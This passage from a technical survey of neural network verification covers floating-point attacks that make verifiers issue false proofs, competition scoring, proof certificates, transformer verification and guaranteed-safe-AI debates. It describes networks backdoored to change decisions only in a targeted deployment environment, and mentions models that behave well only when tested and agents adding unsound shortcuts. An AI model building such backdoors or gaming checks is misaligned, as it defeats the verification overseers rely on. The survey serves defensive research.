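3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that reduced the lead further, until the network misclassified the image.

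The final image is a counterexample to a property that the verifier had "proved". Jia and Rinard tried 32 images per network on five standard implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases the network already misclassified the image from step 2.

Wrong answers were harder to get from CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images, but its looser bounds left a margin that kept it from proving robustness for any of the dimmed ones. To get a wrong answer, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well, giving it a neuron that is never active in exact arithmetic but can become active through rounding.

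For a fixed network, the attack works only on images at the edge of what the verifier can prove. Rounding errors this small would not change the decision on an image where the correct class has a clear lead. The danger is greater when an attacker supplies the network, because later layers can multiply a tiny difference by ten million.

Jia and Rinard recommend bounding the rounding errors in both the verifier and the network, or using quantised networks, whose coarser numbers can eliminate rounding errors. They reject the idea of proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin is large enough.

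### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Some verifiers allow for rounding by lowering every lower bound and raising every upper bound. Szász and colleagues proved that this is not enough, because it only guarantees that the bounds contain the exact result, and the deployed network may compute a different one.

Suppose a verifier evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. If the deployed program adds the same numbers in a different order, it can return 0, which lies outside those bounds. Exact arithmetic would not help, since the verifier would still be analysing the ideal network rather than the deployed program.

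Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with backdoors. Part of such a network detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's decisions only in the targeted environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies at random. A verifier can follow a known order, but the proof then applies only to particular hardware and software.

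### Tests with known answers

Two of the competition's benchmarks come with known answers, so they can expose a false proof even if no tool finds a counterexample.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution. It uses the translation from formulas to networks that researchers had developed to prove that verification is hard. Each network has two outputs. If every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only when all the clauses are true. The second output enforces this condition on the inputs by adding up

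x − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all of them. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues describe how to generate such formulas with known answers. To make a formula with a solution, they choose the solution first and then add random clauses that it satisfies. To make one without a solution, they start with "A" and "not A", which cannot both hold, and repeatedly replace a clause C with "C or B" and "C or not B". Whether B is true or false, one of these two clauses reduces to C, so the formula still has no solution, but the contradiction becomes harder to find.

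SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, tests for false proofs more directly. Its networks are trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss, so a verifier with a faulty proof method may report UNSAT when its own attack fails. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and the results suggest that 46 of them have hidden counterexamples. Five tools proved 14 properties each, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the others and gave a wrong answer on the last one. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found no counterexamples.

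The competition does not yet use the known answers for scoring. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore this for a future edition.

### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

Rounding can also make a counterexample work on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the 2025 competition both with and without a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, SobolBox's error count rose from 55 to 437, and nnenum overtook NNV for fifth place. SobolBox bases its UNSAT answers on sampling, so accepting more counterexamples probably turned many of those answers into errors.

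A tolerance changes the problem the tools have to solve. The network in the worked example has a maximum output of 2, so if a counterexample must have an output of at least 2.00005, none exists and UNSAT is correct. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would count as a counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved UNSAT would lose points.

In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. The input had to meet the input condition exactly, and the output determined the score:

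| Output of the reference run | Points for the tool | Effect on tools that answered UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| violates the property exactly | 10 | penalty |
| misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | none |
| misses by more | −150 | none |

Under this rule, two contradictory answers can both earn full points. This happened at least once in 2026, on the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. No tool was penalized, so at least one instance must have counted as both proved and violated.

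Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The fixed software makes the scoring reproducible, but the reference run also uses rounded numbers, so its result in a borderline case may not hold on every machine.

### The error counts of 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track:

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
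| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure false proofs alone. The competition accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output, and has since fixed it.

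Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright made no errors, but this does not prove they are sound. SobolBox got credit for 204 UNSAT answers and made only two errors, although its method proves nothing. Checks inside a tool can also miss faults. ACT compares its computed bounds with sample runs of the network to detect unsound results, but still made ten errors.

### Verifying the code that runs

Another way to deal with rounding is to verify the program, since its code fixes the number format and much else about the calculation. Manino and colleagues tested this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems written in C. The problems range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each has a known answer, and the property being checked holds in 450 of them.

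One problem concerns the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029, so the property does not hold.

Manino and colleagues ran the 2024 versions of eight general software verifiers for up to 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the problems and gave wrong answers on 3%.

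| Verifier | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

Nearly all the errors were false alarms. Only PeSCo reported false properties as proved, ten in total. (The authors of the study also develop ESBMC, but they did not change it for these tests.)

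Software verifiers did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the problems on average. They solved 3% of the problems on small control networks from VNN-COMP and none on another set of competition networks, so they cannot yet replace neural network verifiers.

The tests have helped find bugs, though. An earlier version of NeuroCodeBench exposed a faulty algorithm in ESBMC that its developers had not noticed. After they worked on these problems, ESBMC's wrong answers on the current set fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but made ten errors, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

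The translation into C also gives an idea of how often rounding matters when nobody is trying to exploit it. Manino and colleagues reran known counterexamples to 208 VNN-COMP properties on the C code. They could not reproduce any counterexample for two properties, and dropped both.

### What a proof certificate contains

A verifier can guard against bugs by supplying a certificate with each UNSAT answer for a simpler program to check. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added such certificates to Marabou in 2022. In 2025, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, published a paper on generating and checking proofs.

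Marabou's certificates rely on a result about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, someone can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 2.5 < 2. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. In outline, such a proof works as follows:

1. The verifier records how it split the query into cases.
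2. For each final case, it records the multipliers that produce a contradiction.
3. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Each split must have one branch with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
4. The checker multiplies and adds the inequalities in each case and confirms the contradiction.

In the worked example, a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need h1 + h2 > 2.5. A certificate could refute the three cases like this:

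| Case | What the checker adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | h1 = 0, h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| both active | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, twice x1 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |

The inequality for h2 in the first row comes from the linear relaxation, which depends on the neuron's limits of −2 and 2. The certificate has to justify these limits too.

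The size of a proof certificate grows with the number of cases. Reluplex made an average of about 37,000 case splits per network to prove the first ACAS Xu property, and a certificate for such a search would need an entry for every case the search ended in.

The checker must be reliable too. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could also affect its results. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and formal proofs about programs. This checker is more trustworthy but slower.

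Even a correctly checked certificate usually applies to an ideal network, computed without rounding errors. It therefore protects against mistakes in the verifier's search, but not against the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built.

### Why VNN-COMP does not require proofs

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal but do not explain why they are not yet required. Two of the organisers, Tobias Ladner and Haoze Wu, co-wrote a 2025 paper on proof production, so lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason.

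A more likely obstacle is that few tools can produce proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues compared a selection of tools in 2025 and credited Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, with producing certificates for neural network queries. Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so requiring proofs now might exclude most entrants.

The organisers would also need a common proof format, a checker that everyone trusts and money for the extra computing time. SV-COMP uses other software verifiers to check the evidence for an answer, but Manino and colleagues warn that these verifiers can be wrong too.

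To produce checkable proofs, the leading tools would have to save information about every case, and they can process thousands of cases per second on a GPU. The α and β values that α,β-CROWN already computes could serve as a certificate. Any permitted values give a valid bound, so a checker could skip the search and recompute the bound for each case from the values the tool found, rounding carefully.

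## How the community responded to large language models

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for VNN-COMP 2026 contains a large language model. The methods behind the competition's tools are hard to apply to these models. Some researchers have applied the methods to small language models or accepted weaker guarantees, while others now verify the programs that language models write.

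### Why attention is hard to bound

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a type of network called a transformer, whose characteristic step is attention. For each pair of tokens, attention computes a score by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores s_1 to s_n into weights,

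w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

and each token then receives a weighted sum of information from the others.

In a ReLU network, a verifier only has to multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give these products as an example of what makes transformers so difficult to verify. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], then (x + 1)(y + 1) cannot be negative, which gives the linear bound

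xy ≥ −x − y − 1

At x = y = 1, this bound is −3, although the true product is 1. Branching also helps less than it does with ReLU, because one split makes a ReLU exactly linear, while a product stays curved no matter how many times the verifier splits its range.

Softmax has a similar problem. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

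Transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides a token's values by their standard deviation. This divisor depends on the input, and if it can get close to zero, the bounds become extremely wide. The α,β-CROWN team avoided the problem in its ViT benchmark by using batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers after training.

### Why the specification is harder still

Brightening a pixel slightly leaves a picture essentially the same, but text has no equivalent small change. Replacing one token gives a different word, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

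*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier cannot prove a claim about all inputs just by running the model, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. A set-based verifier does not need to run the model on each prompt, but it needs a compact description of the whole set.

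Researchers usually draw a small box around the embeddings of a real sentence. Nearly all the points in this box correspond to no text, while a sentence with the same meaning may lie outside it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* makes a related objection to limiting how quickly the network's output can change. Such limits are based on distances between embeddings rather than differences between strings. They also become looser with each layer and prevent the model from focusing its attention sharply on a few tokens.

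The output condition is also hard to specify. For a classifier, it compares a few scores, but nobody has a formula for a harmless answer. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, and whether the answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on what the reader does with it. A developer could train a second network to judge the answers and verify the two together, much as the cGAN benchmark uses one network to assess another's images, but the proof would show only that the second network gives a good score.

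### The difference in size

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | about 4,000 |
| ViT benchmark, two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million |
| VGGNet16, the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 | 138 million |
| Largest open language models | about 1 trillion |

A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16 and 14 million times the size of the vision transformers. The gap is even wider than the difference in size, because a one-pixel change affects few of VGGNet16's early neurons, while a change to one token in a language model can affect every later token from the first attention step on.

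The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and one of them divides each image into just four patches, which it treats as tokens. α,β-CROWN still left many of the ViT instances unresolved.

### Proofs about small transformers

Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues presented an early method in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* at ICLR in 2020. They extended CROWN's linear bounds to attention and tested them on networks that classified text as positive or negative. The bounds were much tighter than those from interval arithmetic.

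*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2021) used zonotopes instead. An ordinary zonotope limits each variable ε separately, which suits inputs whose coordinates are also limited separately. The paper's verifier, DeepT, can also limit several variables jointly, for example by limiting the sum of their squares. On average, it certified input changes 28 times larger than earlier methods could.

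These methods were slow. In *Faith*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the way verifiers compute bounds, which differs a lot from running a network normally. They wrote GPU routines specifically for computing these bounds.

Much of the early research on text concerned replacing words with synonyms, which leaves sentence length unchanged. Inserting or deleting a word is harder to handle because it shifts every later word, and a transformer uses each word's position. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) showed in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* that one layer of a decoder-only transformer, the type used in GPT models, is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time. Their verifier, ARC-Tran, uses this equivalence to cover arbitrary edits to the text.

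*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by leaving some of their parameters adjustable, much as α-CROWN does for ReLU. The team compared these bounds with an existing method that researchers regard as optimal because it minimises a certain average gap. With the adjustable bounds, they proved many properties that existing methods could not, and the advantage grew with network depth. As with ReLU, the bound that fits one step most closely may not give the best bound on the output. Most of the six authors, including Omri Isac, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, have also worked on Marabou. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) is a newer attempt to certify attention.

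A few researchers have moved on to real, though old, language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that GPT-2 small will choose the same next token after small changes to the embeddings. Each certificate covers one token, not a whole answer. The method uses polynomial zonotopes, as CORA does for control systems, and adds equations that the variables ε must satisfy. This representation suits attention because it keeps products exact. If x and y both equal ε, their product is ε², and the verifier can use the fact that ε² is never negative. The paper's other tests use BERT-tiny, a small pretrained model, and synthetic transformers, one of which has only 1,218 parameters.

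In September 2026 Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT group released *ZonoGPT*, subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is the family of shapes that a set-based verifier uses, so the subtitle describes only a step towards verifying large models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the same month, applies CORA's ordinary zonotopes to language models. It accepts that a sound verifier will usually have to leave some queries about large networks undecided.

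### What safeNLP proves

The safeNLP benchmark avoids most of these difficulties by verifying a small classifier that works on the output of a language model. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues built it from two datasets. One contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU law requires a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries, where bad advice could hurt someone. The specifications come from the following procedure:

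1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by asking Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into an embedding with Sentence-BERT, a network that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
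4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

The verifier then has to prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. Each classifier has only 128 hidden neurons, so this is easy for the best tools. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The classifiers failed on 61% of the boxes, even though their developers had trained them against attacks inside such boxes.

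A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, so these failures do not necessarily mean that a user could fool the classifier. A proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which could place a new rephrasing outside the box, or a sentence with a different meaning inside it. It also does not cover the chatbot's reply. The classifier can recognise the question correctly and the chatbot can still claim to be human, unless another part of the system prevents it. The benchmark's proposed use for such classifiers is as filters in larger systems, where the guarantee is useful but incomplete.

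### Guarantees that hold with some probability

Researchers can handle much larger networks if they give up certainty. NNV and n2v, the two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, both include a method based on conformal prediction. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random inputs from the permitted region and run the network on each.
2. Measure how far each output lies from a chosen centre, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
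3. Take the 990th distance as the radius of a ball around the centre.

Another random input is equally likely to take any place in this order, so its output has at least a 990/1,000, or 99%, chance of lying inside the ball. If the whole ball meets the output condition, the network meets the specification with at least that probability.

The calculation does not depend on how the network works, so the network can be any size. But the guarantee is about a random input, and the remaining 1% can contain counterexamples. Random sampling tends to miss adversarial examples. VNN-COMP scores an answer from this method the same as a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many of NNV's 1,028 UNSAT answers came from this method.

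Gagandeep Singh, who worked on DeepZ and DeepPoly at ETH Zurich, now leads a group at the University of Illinois that certifies the behaviour of language models statistically. The user defines a probability distribution over prompts, for example by varying the people mentioned in a question in order to look for bias. The method samples prompts, checks the answers automatically and calculates limits on how often the model fails. If n sampled prompts produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

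1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 prompts, this is just under 1%. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. However, the certificate applies only to prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, not to prompts an attacker would pick. A failure rate of just under 1% would also allow nearly 10,000 bad answers in a million.

Randomized smoothing also covers small changes that an attacker chooses, but only for the smoothed classifier. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Small changes to the input can alter which parts a token goes through.

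*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses probabilistic model checking, a technique for systems that move between states at random. A language model fits this description because it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible continuations of a prompt form a tree that grows too quickly for a checker to examine in full, so the result applies only to that prompt and the part of the tree that was checked.

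### Verifying the code that language models write

Correct behavior is much easier to specify for a program than for a conversation. A programming language has rules for what each instruction does, and researchers have worked on software verifiers for decades. If a language model also writes a proof that its program is correct, a separate checker can examine the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

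Two of the field's founders, David Dill and Clark Barrett, co-wrote Reluplex and later worked on VeriStruct, a 2025 system that uses AI to help verify data structures written in the programming language Rust. VeriStruct relies on Verus, a Rust verifier. *VeruSteer* (2026), which cites VeriStruct, trains a system to decide what to repair next when working with Verus. Barrett is also involved in the company &Truth. It plans to prove AI-generated software correct in the proof language Lean, according to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*.

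Software verification groups are making similar changes. *FM Meets AI* describes how SoSy-Lab, the research group of SV-COMP organiser Dirk Beyer, gives coding agents such as Claude Code access to verification tools. An agent can choose a property, run a suitable tool and interpret the result without manual setup.

AI has also made proofs much faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The essay also describes a team at Microsoft that used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof in weeks.

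In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist from outside the neural network verification community, argues that developers should have powerful neural networks write programs that people can verify, instead of automatically deploying the networks themselves. Tegmark reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, another language for verified programs, and expected them to rise soon.

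Someone still has to write the right specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. And for many tasks people give to language models, such as answering a medical question, no program could replace the model.

Neural network verifiers may still have a role in this work. *Spec2Weights* (2026) is about certifying networks that a language model writes directly from a specification. The specification therefore exists before the network, which is the reverse of the usual order.

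### A verifier written by a language model

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what a program should do and lets a language model write it. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

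The tool vibecheck uses techniques from earlier tools and its own GPU routine for branch and bound, which Bak and Wehbe call "maybe new". In the 2026 competition, vibecheck came second in both tracks and started in 1.7 seconds, compared with 5.6 for α,β-CROWN.

This result lowers the value of an implementation. Teams used to need years to build a competitive verifier, and the code was hard to replace when students left. Now two people with a coding agent can apparently build such a verifier between one competition and the next. A group may no longer gain much by keeping its code private if its papers explain the method.

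Vibecheck's techniques came largely from earlier research, and many of the groups that invented them had tested them in their own hand-built tools, so the result does not show that such tools were unnecessary. The competition also supplied thousands of instances for testing an agent's work, along with published results from other verifiers. Bak has built verifiers and helped run the competition for years, so a beginner with the same agent might not have done as well. Other teams may also have used coding agents without mentioning it.

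α,β-CROWN also kept a lead on some of the hardest problems. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, it proved 27 properties and vibecheck proved 22. New mathematical ideas, such as better bounds for attention, may now matter more than the work of turning known ideas into fast code. Language models are starting to contribute there as well. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), GPT-5 wrote the rules by which a DeepPoly-style verifier bounds each operation. They were as precise as the best handwritten ones, and GPT-5 also produced rules for operations that had none.

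Vibecheck made no errors in the regular track, while several older tools did, so handwritten code does not guarantee soundness. However, nobody has independent evidence for most of vibecheck's 1,947 UNSAT answers. When an agent improves a verifier by running benchmarks, it can clearly see when a counterexample is invalid, but often cannot tell when a proof is invalid. It could therefore introduce an unsound shortcut that no test exposes. There is no sign that this happened with vibecheck, but anyone looking for such a mistake would have to find it in code that no human wrote.

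One partial remedy is to check the bounding rules automatically, as in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025). This can show that a rule is mathematically correct, whether a person or a language model wrote it, but not that the GPU code applies the rule correctly or that the search covers every case. Proof certificates would also cover the code and the search. People would then need to read and trust only the certificate checker, so it would matter much less who wrote the verifier.

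## Contact with alignment research

Neural network verification and alignment research seem to have little contact. Researchers in the two fields mostly cite different papers and use different tools. But several people have worked in both, and since 2015 a few projects have tried to connect them.

### Who cites whom

Reference lists are a rough measure of contact with alignment research. Judging by their titles, none of the 144 references in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues is an alignment paper. The closest are two papers on the safety of medical advice from chatbots and a dataset of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine.

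Alignment papers differ in how much they cite research on network verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for formal guarantees to become central to AI safety, but cites no paper on Reluplex, Marabou, CROWN or ERAN. It refers readers to a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi and an overview by Sanjit Seshia and others for methods of verifying networks, and cites a study that verified a neural controller for a racing car. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a project funded by the Alignment Research Center, cites seven papers on network verification in one paragraph, including those on Reluplex, AI2 and DeepPoly.

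Three reference lists cannot represent two fields, and a paper's title does not always show why someone wrote it. A competition report also mainly cites tools and benchmarks, so an alignment paper would probably appear there only if it had supplied a tool or benchmark.

The author lists show more overlap. Four of the 17 people who wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper also wrote work that Ladner and colleagues cite. Clark Barrett co-wrote the Reluplex paper and the first paper on proof certificates for Marabou. Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote three papers on robustness to camera movements, the subject of the MetaRoom benchmark. Christian Szegedy was first author on the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, and Yoshua Bengio worked on networks with binary weights. Barrett and Zhao were contributing authors on the guaranteed safe AI paper, and Szegedy and Bengio belonged to its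 core group.

### Links before 2024

In 2015, two years before Reluplex, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities for robust and beneficial AI. It included verification, which means checking whether a system meets its formal requirements. It listed validity separately, meaning whether a system that meets those requirements could still do something unwanted. Alignment researchers have since focused more on validity.

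Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind described a programme for "robust and verified AI" in 2019. It combined searching for violations of a specification, training networks to meet it and proving that they do. Two of the people involved, Sven Gowal and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, had helped develop interval bound propagation. Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, who both co-wrote the Reluplex paper, have directed Stanford's Center for AI Safety.

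Alignment funders have also paid for robustness research. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest, funded work on adversarial examples at several universities, including work by Aleksander Madry's group at MIT. These grants supported robustness research in general, so they are not evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted better verifiers.

### What guaranteed safe AI would verify

Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring developers of safety-critical AI to supply a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

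Most competition queries have no world model, so a verifier can only check how a network's outputs relate to its inputs. Closed-loop verification adds a simple world model, the equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues would extend this approach to household robots, medical diagnosis and the climate.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which includes formal proofs, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. The paper sets level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee. A sound competition tool that returns UNSAT would arguably reach level 9.

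Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. Most competition benchmarks are at level 3, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties. A level 7 specification would contain everything people might want in any situation. A competition proof therefore differs from guaranteed safe AI mostly in what it proves, rather than in how strong the proof is.

The difference matters because alignment researchers worry about large models whose goals nobody knows. A model might learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, or behave well only when it detects a test. A proof could in principle rule out the second danger, because it covers inputs that no tester would think to try. But someone would have to describe those inputs and write a formula for bad behaviour.

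Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of writing a specification with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs from its weights. Simpler substitutes for "harm" may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for them.

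One suggested starting point is to define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. This is precise enough for a formula, but someone still has to choose the default, assign a value to every outcome and model the consequences of each action. Its proponents acknowledge that this would be a challenge in a complex world model.

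### Checking the output instead of the network

Much of this agenda does not require verifying a large neural network. A guarantee can cover the system's output instead. For example, if a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a verifier can check that the two programs are equivalent without examining the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss replacing deployed networks with ordinary software that people can verify. This is probably part of why they had little need to cite the tools that compete in VNN-COMP.

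In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, one of their co-authors, argues for such software on the grounds that even if a program and its proof are very hard to find, a checker with about 300 lines of Python can confirm that the proof is valid. He reported that AI systems could prove existing programs correct in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier.

Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. People can write down only a modest part of what they know, and cats can write down none. If the conjecture is wrong, verified programs may remain unable to do things such as recognise a pedestrian in a photograph.

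### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dickson (2024) argued that proofs work on systems with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argued, a prover would still need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson added that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

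Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, made a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would need a model of human biology, which Hatfield-Dodds compared to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed using AI to write verified software, but denied that this could replace work on AI safety. A developer who gave up generally capable AI for verified tools would also be at a competitive disadvantage.

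Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In another reply to Dickson, Agustín Martínez Suñe pointed out that guaranteed safe AI does not require a zero failure rate. The specification can include probabilities, and the guarantee can be a bound on the chance of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already explained how such a bound could allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The property then holds in reality with probability at least

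(1 − ε)^n

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 37% with ε = 0.001 and about 90% with ε = 0.0001. This answers the complaint that the approach promises certainty, but someone still has to justify the value of ε, and Dickson's objection applies to that value as much as to the model.

They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough for an accurate world model to be possible. This is less convincing, because a system can cause harm without predicting it, and if it does have an accurate model, that model may be in a form that no person can inspect. Their third argument is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a real advantage for a regulator, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

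Human behaviour is especially hard to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Set-based verifiers treat uncertain inputs the same way. But if the set includes everything that a persuasive AI could talk someone into doing, it may be too large for a useful proof.

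The critics and defenders agree most about software. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed much of the plan as infeasible in the near term but considered AI-assisted software security worth saving. Dickson's main objection is much weaker for software because programs have exact rules, although a proof about a program does not protect against an attack on the hardware.

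### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about a network by using mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a network's weights to find out how it computes its answers.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" aims to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. Each bound applies to accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs. Unlike local robustness, which must hold for every input in a small region, this property covers the whole input space and permits some mistakes.

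The mechanism found in the weights is simple. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it, and it copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

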